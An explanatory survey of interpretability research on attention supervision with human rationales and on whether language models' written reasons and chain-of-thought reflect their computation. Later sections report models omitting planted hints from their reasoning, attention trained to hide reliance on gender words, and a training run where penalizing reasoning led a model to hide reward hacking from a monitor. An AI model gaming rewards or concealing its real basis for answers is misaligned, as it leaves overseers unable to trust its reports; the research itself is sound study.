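1. Extract the attention weights. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each text and predicts the label from that marker's representation. Researchers take the weights that the marker gives to each word, often in the last layer only, and average them over the attention heads. Suppose these are 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25.
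2. Turn the highlight into a distribution. The highlight is a row of marks, 0, 1, 0, 0, but attention weights add up to 1. A common conversion gives word $i$, with mark $r_i$, the target $e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$. Here that is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words.
3. Measure the difference. The average squared difference between the weights and the targets is about 0.006.
4. Add this penalty, $L_r$, to the ordinary classification loss $L_c$, which measures how wrong the predicted label is:

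$$L = L_c + \lambda L_r.$$

Training then adjusts the network to lower the total. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and it must be chosen carefully because the two losses can differ enormously in size. On film reviews, the squared-error penalty for an untrained BERT averages less than one millionth. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the penalty so that it started out equal to the classification loss, then searched for the best $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 100.

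The conversion in step 2 gives marked words less attention than it might seem to. The average film review in their data has 489 words or pieces of words, of which annotators marked 33. For a review like that, the target gives the marked words a total of only about 16% of the attention, so a model could match it perfectly and still put most of its attention on unmarked words. In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) get a sharper target by multiplying the marks by a constant before the conversion. With a constant of 3, the target for "hate" rises from 0.475 to 0.87.

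### Early gains

The first gains from training on human rationales did not involve attention weights. Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier to be less confident about reviews when the passages marked by annotators were deleted. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. But *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found, unexpectedly, that rationales generated by a program helped just as much as human ones.

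In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two networks on the same film reviews. Both networks assigned weights to whole sentences. One learned its weights from the labels alone. The other learned to predict whether the annotator had marked each sentence, and used that probability as the weight. The second network was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%, but the difference amounts to only three of the 200 test reviews.

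Crowdworkers compared the two networks on the 166 reviews that both had labelled correctly. For each review, they saw the three sentences each network had weighted most and judged which set better supported the label. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and judged the sets equal for the rest. In one positive review, the network trained without rationales gave the most weight to a remark about the limits of New York society, which is part of the plot, while the rationale-trained network gave the most weight to "the performances are absolutely breathtaking."

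That is a clear gain in plausibility, but the crowdworkers judged how well the sentences supported the label and could not tell which sentences either network relied on. On the few reviews that both networks got wrong, the rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the weights determined how much each sentence contributed and the highlighted sentences may have caused the mistake, but such highlighting would make the mistake harder for a user to notice.

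Choi and colleagues improved a network's accuracy on film reviews without asking anyone to mark individual texts. They used emotional words from a public dictionary as the target for attention, which raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.3%. They then tested each dictionary word by setting its attention weight to zero, and lowered the word's target if the prediction hardly changed. Retraining the network with the corrected targets raised accuracy to 90.1%. The correction replaced some of the general human judgement about words with evidence of how the network used them. Marks that people made on individual reviews worked better than the uncorrected dictionary, but Choi and colleagues had only 500 such reviews.

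### Random words

If programs and dictionaries can supply useful marks, perhaps the marks don't need to be good reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by giving some models random words as a target. For each text, they picked as many words as the human rationale contained, avoiding the words people had marked where possible. They trained BERT and the newer DeBERTa on film reviews, short film-review sentences, hate speech and comments for or against a topic, using five different penalties.

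Supervising attention with random words often helped about as much as supervising it with human rationales. With 500 film reviews for training, BERT's F1 was 0.74 without attention supervision, 0.81 to 0.92 with human rationales, and 0.80 to 0.92 with random words, depending on the penalty. With only 100 reviews, human rationales did better than random words under four of the five penalties, so the choice of words may matter more when data are very scarce. These figures are averages of three training runs, and the runs without supervision varied a lot.

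The proposed explanation is that any attention target adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its examples. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorizing individual texts. BERT without attention supervision began to memorize the texts after about 100 training steps. The supervised models didn't, and their progress looked much the same with human rationales as with random words. This is good evidence that attention supervision hinders memorizing, and that effect would explain gains that don't depend on which words people mark.

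It also undermines the natural reading of earlier studies, that a model has learned to use better evidence if it becomes more accurate and its attention matches human rationales better. The two improvements can have separate causes, and a comparison with no supervision at all can't show whether they do.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also looked for a change using SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values that doesn't use the attention weights. On the full set of film reviews, one penalty raised the AUC between BERT's attention and the human rationales from 0.64 to 0.70, while the AUC between SHAP's scores and the same rationales went from 0.61 to 0.60. SHAP's scores matched the human rationales better when a model was more accurate, but they didn't follow the changes in attention.

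### Planted punctuation

Human rationales did better than random words in one test. The researchers altered some of 500 film reviews so that punctuation revealed the label. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the trained models on reviews with the same pattern, reviews with the pattern reversed, and unaltered reviews. A model that relies on the punctuation should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

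BERT scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the first set, however it was trained. With the squared-error penalty, its F1 scores on the other two were:

| Training reviews altered | Attention target | Reversed punctuation | Unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 25% | Random words | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 25% | Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 50% | None | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 50% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.80 |
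| 50% | Human rationales | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 75% | None | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 75% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 75% | Human rationales | 0.01 | 0.83 |

It matters here which words people marked, because only the human rationales drew the model's attention towards words that express an opinion. The random targets also drew attention away from exclamation marks and question marks, because they never included them.

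The improvement on reversed punctuation is small in absolute terms. Guessing would score about 0.5, so at 0.27 BERT was still mostly following the punctuation when it conflicted with the words. The best result is on unaltered reviews when 75% of the training reviews were altered. Without rationales, BERT could classify most of the training reviews without learning what the words meant, and it did very poorly on reviews where the punctuation didn't indicate the label. With rationales, it scored 0.83 on them. The rationales apparently taught BERT to use the words as well as the punctuation.

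Squared error was also the most favourable penalty for BERT. Under the other four, BERT trained with human rationales scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on reversed punctuation at the 25% level. DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation, scoring 0.51 on the same test without supervision. Its results with supervision were mixed. Under one penalty it scored 0.73 with human rationales and 0.52 with random words, but under another it scored 0.71 with human rationales and 0.74 with random words. The scores varied widely between training runs.

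SHAP scores barely reflected the change in BERT's behaviour. At the 75% level, human rationales raised BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews by 0.28, while the match between SHAP's scores and the rationales rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. A nearly constant match is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the model. The measure may be too coarse to detect such changes, since it compares the marked words with everything else in the review, and punctuation is a small part of that.

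The test suits human rationales particularly well because people don't consider a question mark evidence that a film is bad. But spurious correlations can also involve words that people do mark. If annotators of hate speech often highlight the names of the groups under attack, training a model to focus on those names could strengthen its tendency to flag harmless posts that mention them.

### Changing the top layer only

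Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, suggest how attention can change so much while the basis of the predictions hardly changes. They trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews, repeating each experiment 15 times, and used rationales derived from people's sentiment labels for phrases. They compared supervision that penalized the top layer's attention weights with supervision that penalized a score based on the whole network, such as *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.

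They then checked the result with attribution methods not used in training. One, DecompX, splits each representation into the contributions of individual words and tracks these contributions through the network. The first three columns of figures below are AUC scores for the match with human rationales, and the last two are F1 scores for classification.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | Film sentences | Full film reviews |
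|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.585 | 0.944 | 0.910 |
| Top-layer attention, ordinary penalty | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.584 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.576 | 0.945 | 0.906 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.896 |

The ordinary penalty more than doubled the match between top-layer attention and the human rationales, but did not change the match for DecompX. The lower layers have already mixed the words' representations, so the network can put its final weights on the marked words and still use information from all the others. When Ferreira and colleagues measured the match at each layer, only the top layer had changed.

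A rollout objective is harder to satisfy in this way because rollout involves every layer. With the ordinary penalty, training hardly improved even rollout's own match with the rationales. The researchers then imposed a strict limit that required training to bring the mismatch close to the lowest value they had found possible. This changed the whole network, and every attribution method they tried agreed better with the rationales. But the classifier got worse, both on sentences like its training data and on full reviews.

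The models that relied more on the words people mark were less accurate, and the model that improved modestly on full reviews apparently didn't rely more on those words. Much of its improvement came from fewer bad training runs, which fits the idea that supervision mainly makes training more stable. Across runs, a closer match with human rationales didn't predict better performance on full reviews.

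This doesn't prove that relying on human reasons is harmful in itself. The limit is extreme, and a highlight is usually incomplete. A model forced to concentrate on "moving and funny" may miss the "but" that shows how the reviewer weighed the film's faults. A milder limit might work better. Ferreira and colleagues also studied only one pretrained model and one task.

### A hate speech study that reports gains

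Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained BERT on about 20,000 English posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech, and supervised only one of its 144 attention heads. The model scored 0.539 on ERASER's measure of span overlap with human rationales, 2.4 times the best earlier result. Its accuracy was 69.6%, close to an ordinary BERT's 69.0%. The researchers conclude that the model learns to focus on the same evidence as the annotators.

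The gain is large because they took the explanation from the same head they had trained to imitate the rationales, so the score mainly shows that the training worked. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 100 increased the span score from 0.019 to 0.572 but left classification performance about the same. We would expect this from Ferreira and colleagues' results, since a penalty on one head leaves the other 143 free to carry whatever information the model was using before.

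The paper's other measures show no similar gain. The supervised head scored lower than an ordinary BERT's attention on AUPRC, which needs no cut-off (0.753 against 0.778), and on comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.447), but slightly better on sufficiency. The contrast is sharper on Portuguese posts, where removing the words that the supervised head picked lowered confidence by 0.454, while removing the words that LIME picked for the same type of model without rationale supervision lowered it by 0.909. LIME's words agreed less with the human rationales but seem to have mattered much more to the prediction.

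The results on fairness are mixed. Compared with an ordinary BERT, the supervised model was better at recognizing toxic posts that mention an identity group, but worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones when both mention such a group. The rationales probably didn't cause the worse performance, because that score barely changed when the researchers varied the penalty's weight, even down to zero.

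The two camps therefore agree more about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Attention supervision nearly always brings the supervised weights closer to the human rationales. Whether a study finds other changes depends on what it measures (other attributions, accuracy or behaviour on altered texts) and on how much of the network the penalty reaches. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise describes earlier results as heterogeneous, and explores whether the sufficiency of the rationales affects how much a model learns from them.

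### Training attention to look acceptable

Ferreira and colleagues' network hid its use of unmarked words, although nobody intended it to. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) produced the same effect deliberately in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. Lipton, who had warned against optimizing explanations to please people, co-wrote that paper.

Their main example is a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to strengthen the pattern. They then drew up a list of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty for attending to them:

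$$L_r = -\log(1 - \alpha_F),$$

where $\alpha_F$ is the total attention on forbidden words. If these words get half the attention, the penalty is 0.69, and if they get 1% it is about 0.01. Nothing in the formula penalizes the network for *using* the words.

One network put 50.3% of its attention on gender words. After training with a penalty on that attention, it put less than 0.01% there, and its accuracy went from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network of the same type trained without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalized network must still have been using them.

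In a second, stricter test, the researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. The network was right 63.3% of the time without the pronouns and every time with them, even when the penalty had reduced its attention on pronouns to practically zero. The method worked less well on this network when the forbidden words made up an entire film review and the only other text was an irrelevant sentence after it. The network then lost much of its accuracy, though BERT lost almost none.

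Pruthi and colleagues found that the networks got around the penalty in two ways. A network that reads words in sequence can copy information about "she" into the representations of neighbouring words before it applies attention. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, this network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. In the same test, the accuracy of a simpler network with no connections between words fell to about 50%. Its representations of the forbidden words had instead become larger during training. A weight of 0.01 on a representation 50 times as large contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original.

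Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both networks used gender. They also rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated attention scored 2.67, not far below the original's 3.00. Wiegreffe and Pinter's altered attention, which put most of its weight on a single uninformative word, scored only 1.00. The manipulated attention was more convincing than theirs because it still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

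Three students are a small panel, but the argument depends mostly on the networks' accuracy. It also applies to developers with better intentions. One of the five penalties in Herrewijnen and colleagues' study adapts this one by replacing the forbidden words with the words outside the human rationale. When a developer uses it to teach a model good reasons, the network can likewise move attention away from those words while still using the information in them.

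### What a more human-looking map establishes

When attention matches human rationales better after supervision, training has changed the attention weights as intended, and people will probably find the highlights more convincing. But we can't infer that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that the model has stopped using the others.

A close match between a model's attention and human rationales doesn't show that the model learned anything from them. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) found that one type of attention had similarly high overlap with human rationales whether the rationales or more labelled medical reports were added to the training data.

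A model's attention can match the annotators' highlights even when its label is wrong. One of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples is a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes, which annotators had labelled as hate speech. After supervision, the model's attention moved to the words of the comparison, which the annotators had highlighted. The probability it assigned to hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but it still labelled the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

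To find out whether a model has stopped relying on a feature, developers have to change that feature and see whether the predicted label changes. In the planted-punctuation test with 25% of the reviews altered, training on human rationales raised the match between BERT's attention and people's marks from 0.61 to 0.69, but BERT still misclassified most of the reviews with reversed punctuation.

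## Do reasons written by language models explain their answers?

A language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer. Some written reasoning does help produce the answer, but neither reading it carefully nor comparing it with human rationales is enough to show that it did.

Researchers who supervise attention have to add human rationales to a model's training deliberately. Language models learn from human reasons without this step, because they are first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of which consists of people justifying things. When asked why a review is positive, a language model can mark words in the review, write a reason or produce several paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning. Researchers call the reasons that a model produces for its own output *self-explanations*.

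Lipton discussed a similar early system, by Krening and colleagues, in which one model chose actions and a second learned from human players how to explain them. A language model does both with one network, which looks like an improvement.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that the reasons language models write explain their answers. They argue that a model writes its reason by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. This claim is a little too strong, because a transformer that writes a reason after its answer can still draw on the representations it computed while producing the answer. But ordinary training favours text that people would write or approve of. Those people couldn't see the representations, so the training doesn't test whether the reason describes them accurately.

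This also limits Ju and colleagues' point that agreement with human rationales is informative when an explanation method hasn't learned from those rationales. A language model has learned from human reasons in some form, so its highlights may match an annotator's only because it has learned what people mark.

### Model-written highlights and human ones

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to classify texts and to pick out the words that mattered. The models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. There were three tasks:

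- **Sentiment.** The models judged single sentences from film reviews. About eight people had marked each of 263 English sentences. Another 250 sentences came in English, Danish and Italian, with two annotators per language.
- **Forced labour.** The models read English news articles, which averaged 945 words or pieces of words, and answered whether each one contained evidence of a particular warning sign, such as excessive overtime.
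- **Climate claims.** The models got 104 claims, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and marked words that supported or contradicted the claim before judging it.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the model and the people agree, counting words that both left unmarked, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose an annotator and a model each mark five words of a 20-word sentence and have three in common. They agree on 16 words, so $p_o$ is 0.8. By chance they would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625 of the words, so kappa is about 0.47. That is a typical result for the film sentences, and the harder tasks scored lower:

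| Task | Classification score (F1) | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, all languages | 0.84–1.00 | Mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
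| Climate claims | 0.24–0.45 | 0.12–0.24 |

The agreement scores cover only texts that the model classified correctly, so wrong answers can't explain the low scores. Some scores are low partly because the evidence is less obvious. Articles about overtime and violence contain telltale words like "hours" and "violence", but the words marked for abuse of vulnerability were often general ones like "workers", which appear throughout the collection.

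People didn't agree well on the climate claims either. Their average kappa with one another was 0.36, so Gemma's 0.24 is less of a failure than it seems. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no mention of where or since when, and one of the passages to judge it by mentioned bears but not polar bears. Human disagreement is less of an excuse for forced labour, where two people's annotations of the same 100 articles had an intersection over union of 0.73, which is high for rationales.

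Higher accuracy also didn't mean higher agreement with people. Gemma and Llama agreed with people most on the forced-labour articles, although Gemma was the least accurate of the four models. One possible reason is that highlights were scored only where the model's answer was correct. A model that recognizes only the blatant cases is then scored only on those, where the words to mark are obvious.

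Brandl and Eberle think the models probably saw the film sentences in training, because they are an old and popular test set. They can't rule out that the models also saw rationales for the sentences.

### Masking the highlighted words

Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness on the sentiment and forced-labour tasks. They masked the highlighted words a few at a time and measured how much the correct answer's lead in probability over the alternative fell. They did the same with words highlighted by humans and words selected by two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and one that multiplies each input by its gradient.

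The models' own highlights did at least as well as the human ones. Masking the first 5% to 10% of the text produced the steepest falls with the models' highlights and generally smaller ones with the attribution methods. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations identify words the models depend on.

The comparison with attributions favors the highlights, though. A highlight doesn't rank its words, so the researchers searched each one for the words whose masking hurt the prediction most and masked those first. The attribution methods had to rely on their own rankings. When the researchers masked the highlighted words in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared. So the highlights do contain influential words, but the researchers needed the search to identify them.

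The comparison with human highlights is fairer, because they got the same help, and more revealing. The annotators had never seen these models, but they understood the texts well enough to choose words that also lowered the models' confidence when masked. A model that passes the same test may be relying on the same general knowledge of what forced labour looks like, without any insight into its own workings.

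The methods also chose different kinds of words. In the forced-labour articles, people's most influential words were often narrative, such as "She told me". The models' highlights had more facts and figures, such as place names and references to the Global Slavery Index. The attribution methods picked out "Reuters", "CNN" and the special marker that opens every input. Brandl and Eberle suggest that models need such markers for their internal processing, so a high score for one may be correct but useless to a reader. "Reuters" is a bad reason to conclude that an article describes forced labour, but if an answer did depend on it, a developer would want to know, and a model trained on human reasons is unlikely to mention it.

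### When does a reason earn the name of explanation?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three achievements that researchers tend to conflate when language models are used to account for people's decisions. Suppose a woman turns down a gamble. A model that predicted this deserves credit for *decision prediction*. If it also writes that she feared the loss more than she valued the gain, and psychologists find that sensible, it deserves credit for *rationale generation*. *Decision explanation* requires evidence that fear of loss shaped her choice, because risk aversion, inattention or a rule of thumb might have led her to the same one.

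Wang argues that current evidence mostly supports the first two claims. A good predictor followed by a good storyteller would pass the usual tests without tracking why anyone chose anything. To earn the third kind of credit, researchers should:

1. say what the explanation is supposed to get right, such as a person's sensitivity to losses or the information she attended to;
2. show that the evidence separates it from weaker rivals, such as a system that writes its reasons after learning the choice;
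3. use a test that suits the target, for instance changing which outcomes count as losses;
4. limit the claim to the tasks and people they tested.

The same steps apply to a model's explanation of its own answer. Suppose a language model labels the review "Slow to start, but moving and funny by the end!" positive and cites "moving and funny". The model might be able to defend any label. To check, a researcher could tell it that it had answered *negative* and ask why. If it cites "slow to start" just as fluently, as people did when they defended photographs they hadn't chosen, the quality of its first reason is no evidence of how it reached its first answer. Wang suggests tests of this kind, in which researchers withhold or swap the outcome.

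*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a related experiment on language models that act as judges. The models compared two summaries of the same document, one by an older extraction program and one by a language model, and explained their preference. The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels showing which system had written them. Sometimes the labels were true, sometimes they were swapped, and sometimes they were replaced by an official-looking badge that carried no information. The researchers report that both the judgements and the reasons shifted substantially towards the labels. They also measured how much the reasons changed when the verdict stayed the same, which is a good way to detect fabricated reasons because neither the summaries nor the verdict can account for the change.

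One proposed remedy is to make the judge first write notes with quoted evidence, lock them, and then score the summaries from the notes alone. This made the judges much less sensitive to labels. The procedure reverses Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify, where the label is predicted first, so it is open to their earlier objection that whatever selects the evidence may already have decided the answer.

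Wang's standard requires researchers to rule out only the rival explanations that their own design makes plausible. Requiring them to rule out every conceivable one could be too demanding. A model's reason that doesn't meet the standard can still be a useful hypothesis about the model. For example, anyone can test "it relied on 'moving and funny'" by editing the review.

### Reasoning written before the answer

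The reasons discussed so far mostly came after the answer. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, it might work out that the third side is 13 cm and then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Because the steps come first, they could be part of how the model reaches its answer.

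Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that people can't take this for granted. They require four things of a faithful chain:

- *Causal relevance*: the steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the steps. This fails if someone slips the wrong total of 32 cm into the question and the model copies it without mentioning that it did.
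- *Completeness*: the steps include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets proper standards, such as those of logic.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't belong in a definition of faithfulness. A model can reason badly, and when it does, a developer needs an accurate record of the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this when they say soundness is not strictly required, but they then list all four conditions as jointly necessary.

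Their evidence relates to all four conditions. They describe "silent error correction", in which a model makes a mistake in one step and later uses the right figure without comment. For instance, it calculates the third side as 16 cm and then adds 13. Such a chain of reasoning is unsound and omits whatever produced the right figure.

Other researchers planted an influence in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose the option in that position on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% when that option was wrong. They justified the choice in their reasoning without ever mentioning its position. Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer into the question as a hint. The models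 usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another part did the calculation. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. People explain sums this way, and the model's training data presumably contained thousands of such explanations. This is a clear case of a model giving a human reason instead of describing its own process. The reason is still a good justification, because the schoolbook method gives the right answer.

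These models are all a year or more old, and the rates vary widely with the model and the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which was specially trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen's group found a rate of only 39% for R1, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is. Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept the warning but consider even a moderate rate of unfaithfulness dangerous where people rely on the reasoning.

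Many researchers assume that a model's chain-of-thought reasoning reflects how it computed its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o classify what each one assumed. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. One such method is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning steps. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 depended on this assumption.

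### When the writing carries the computation

The argument that written reasons do explain answers is strongest for difficult problems. A model can often produce $\sqrt{144} = 12$ directly, so it is no surprise that it still gives this answer after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues found. If a problem takes more work than the model can do all at once, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so a wrong intermediate result should lead to a wrong answer.

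Barez and colleagues discuss several studies that treat written reasoning as a way to monitor models. In one, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading the reasoning could detect when models cheated on tasks during training. The reasoning needn't be complete for this, as long as it contains some sign of the cheating. Emmons and colleagues argue that models have difficulty evading a monitor when the task forces them to reason in writing.

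When a language model's written reasoning is part of the computation that produces its answer, it has a claim to transparency that a human rationale can't have, because an annotator's highlights play no part in a classifier's prediction. If editing the written steps changes the answer, they pass the test that Gao, Meng and colleagues set for intrinsic interpretability, and Lipton's category of post hoc explanations doesn't fit them. They are only partly transparent, though, because what the network does between steps remains opaque.

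Text can also help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Pfau and colleagues trained models to solve problems they had previously failed by letting them write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Other researchers found that models trained on corrupted reasoning steps could do about as well as models trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit apparently comes from having more steps in which to compute. Removing the text would lower accuracy in these cases too, so a drop in accuracy shows that the model needed some text there, but not necessarily the argument a reader sees.

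Editing single steps is more informative, but it has the same problem as deleting words from film reviews. The model might never write the altered chain itself, so the model's response may reflect the oddity of the text. It makes sense to check written reasoning task by task, as Barez and colleagues also conclude. A chain that works through a long calculation deserves more trust than three paragraphs on why a review is positive, because the model could probably have labelled the review without them.

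### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can also change what a model's reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

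Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was cheating more. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

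The run was small and not part of any production model. When it ended, most of the shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning, so the reasoning still had some value. But the run shows the same pattern that Pruthi and colleagues found when they penalized attention to gendered words, this time in a much more capable system. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

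The same caution should apply to human rationales. A developer might reward a model for writing reasoning that resembles the reasons annotators give. If the model sometimes relies on question marks, the reward would discourage it from mentioning them, since no annotator does, but might not stop it from relying on them. The reasoning would score higher for plausibility but be less useful for finding the fault.

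### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Plausibility has another weakness as a standard for reasons written by a model, because the reasons can change what people find plausible. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, half of them about social situations. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, making 200 pairs. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against the answer in each pair. For instance, it argued that a bedroom is a good place to listen to talk radio in private, and also that it is not, because many households share their bedrooms.

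People then rated how plausible each *answer* was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each pair in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study.

| Average rating | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct answer | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
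| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, by more than a point when the answer was correct. Arguments for an answer raised its rating by nearly half a point when it was wrong, but lowered it when it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious, perhaps because they infer that an answer that needs explaining is only plausible.

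The most important measure is the gap between correct and wrong answers, which without arguments was 1.76 points for the social questions and 1.94 for the general ones. Supporting arguments for both answers cut it to 1.03 and 1.05. People were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones after reading a reason for each, even though the arguments added no facts about the situation and the questions were about everyday life and required no expertise. The shift from supporting arguments on the social questions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other shifts were clear.

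The participants weren't rating explanations, so the study doesn't measure the plausibility of explanations, but it does undermine one way of measuring it. When researchers ask people how convincing a model's reason is, they hope that people will compare the reason with their own view. If the reason has already shifted that view, a high rating partly measures persuasion. Measuring overlap with highlights that annotators made beforehand avoids this problem, because the annotators never saw the model's argument. The problem would return if annotators could see a model's suggestions while marking their rationales.

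A convincing reason is also poor evidence that the answer is right, even setting aside what caused the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues describe research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong, an effect called *adversarial helpfulness*. They add that expertise matters. A patient may accept a diagnosis because the explanation is full of medical terms, while a doctor would notice that the terms don't make sense together.

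### Judging a reason by its use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their *actionability*, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They are sceptical about the usual tests of faithfulness for language models. The same question can get different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer being explained.

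These difficulties are real and call for better tests, with repeated runs and controls for harmless changes of wording, but they are not a reason to drop the question of faithfulness. The paper itself treats actionability as a complement to faithfulness and states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of self-explanations as questionably faithful but potentially highly actionable. The conflict mostly disappears once we consider what the user wants to do. The paper proposes, among other things, that a model give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. She can check that evidence against the patient, so the reasons can serve as justifications even if they don't reflect how the model produced them. But a developer who wants to repair the model, or a regulator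 who wants to know whether it discriminates, needs faithful reasons because they have to act on the model itself. A good argument that played no part in the model's decisions would mislead them.

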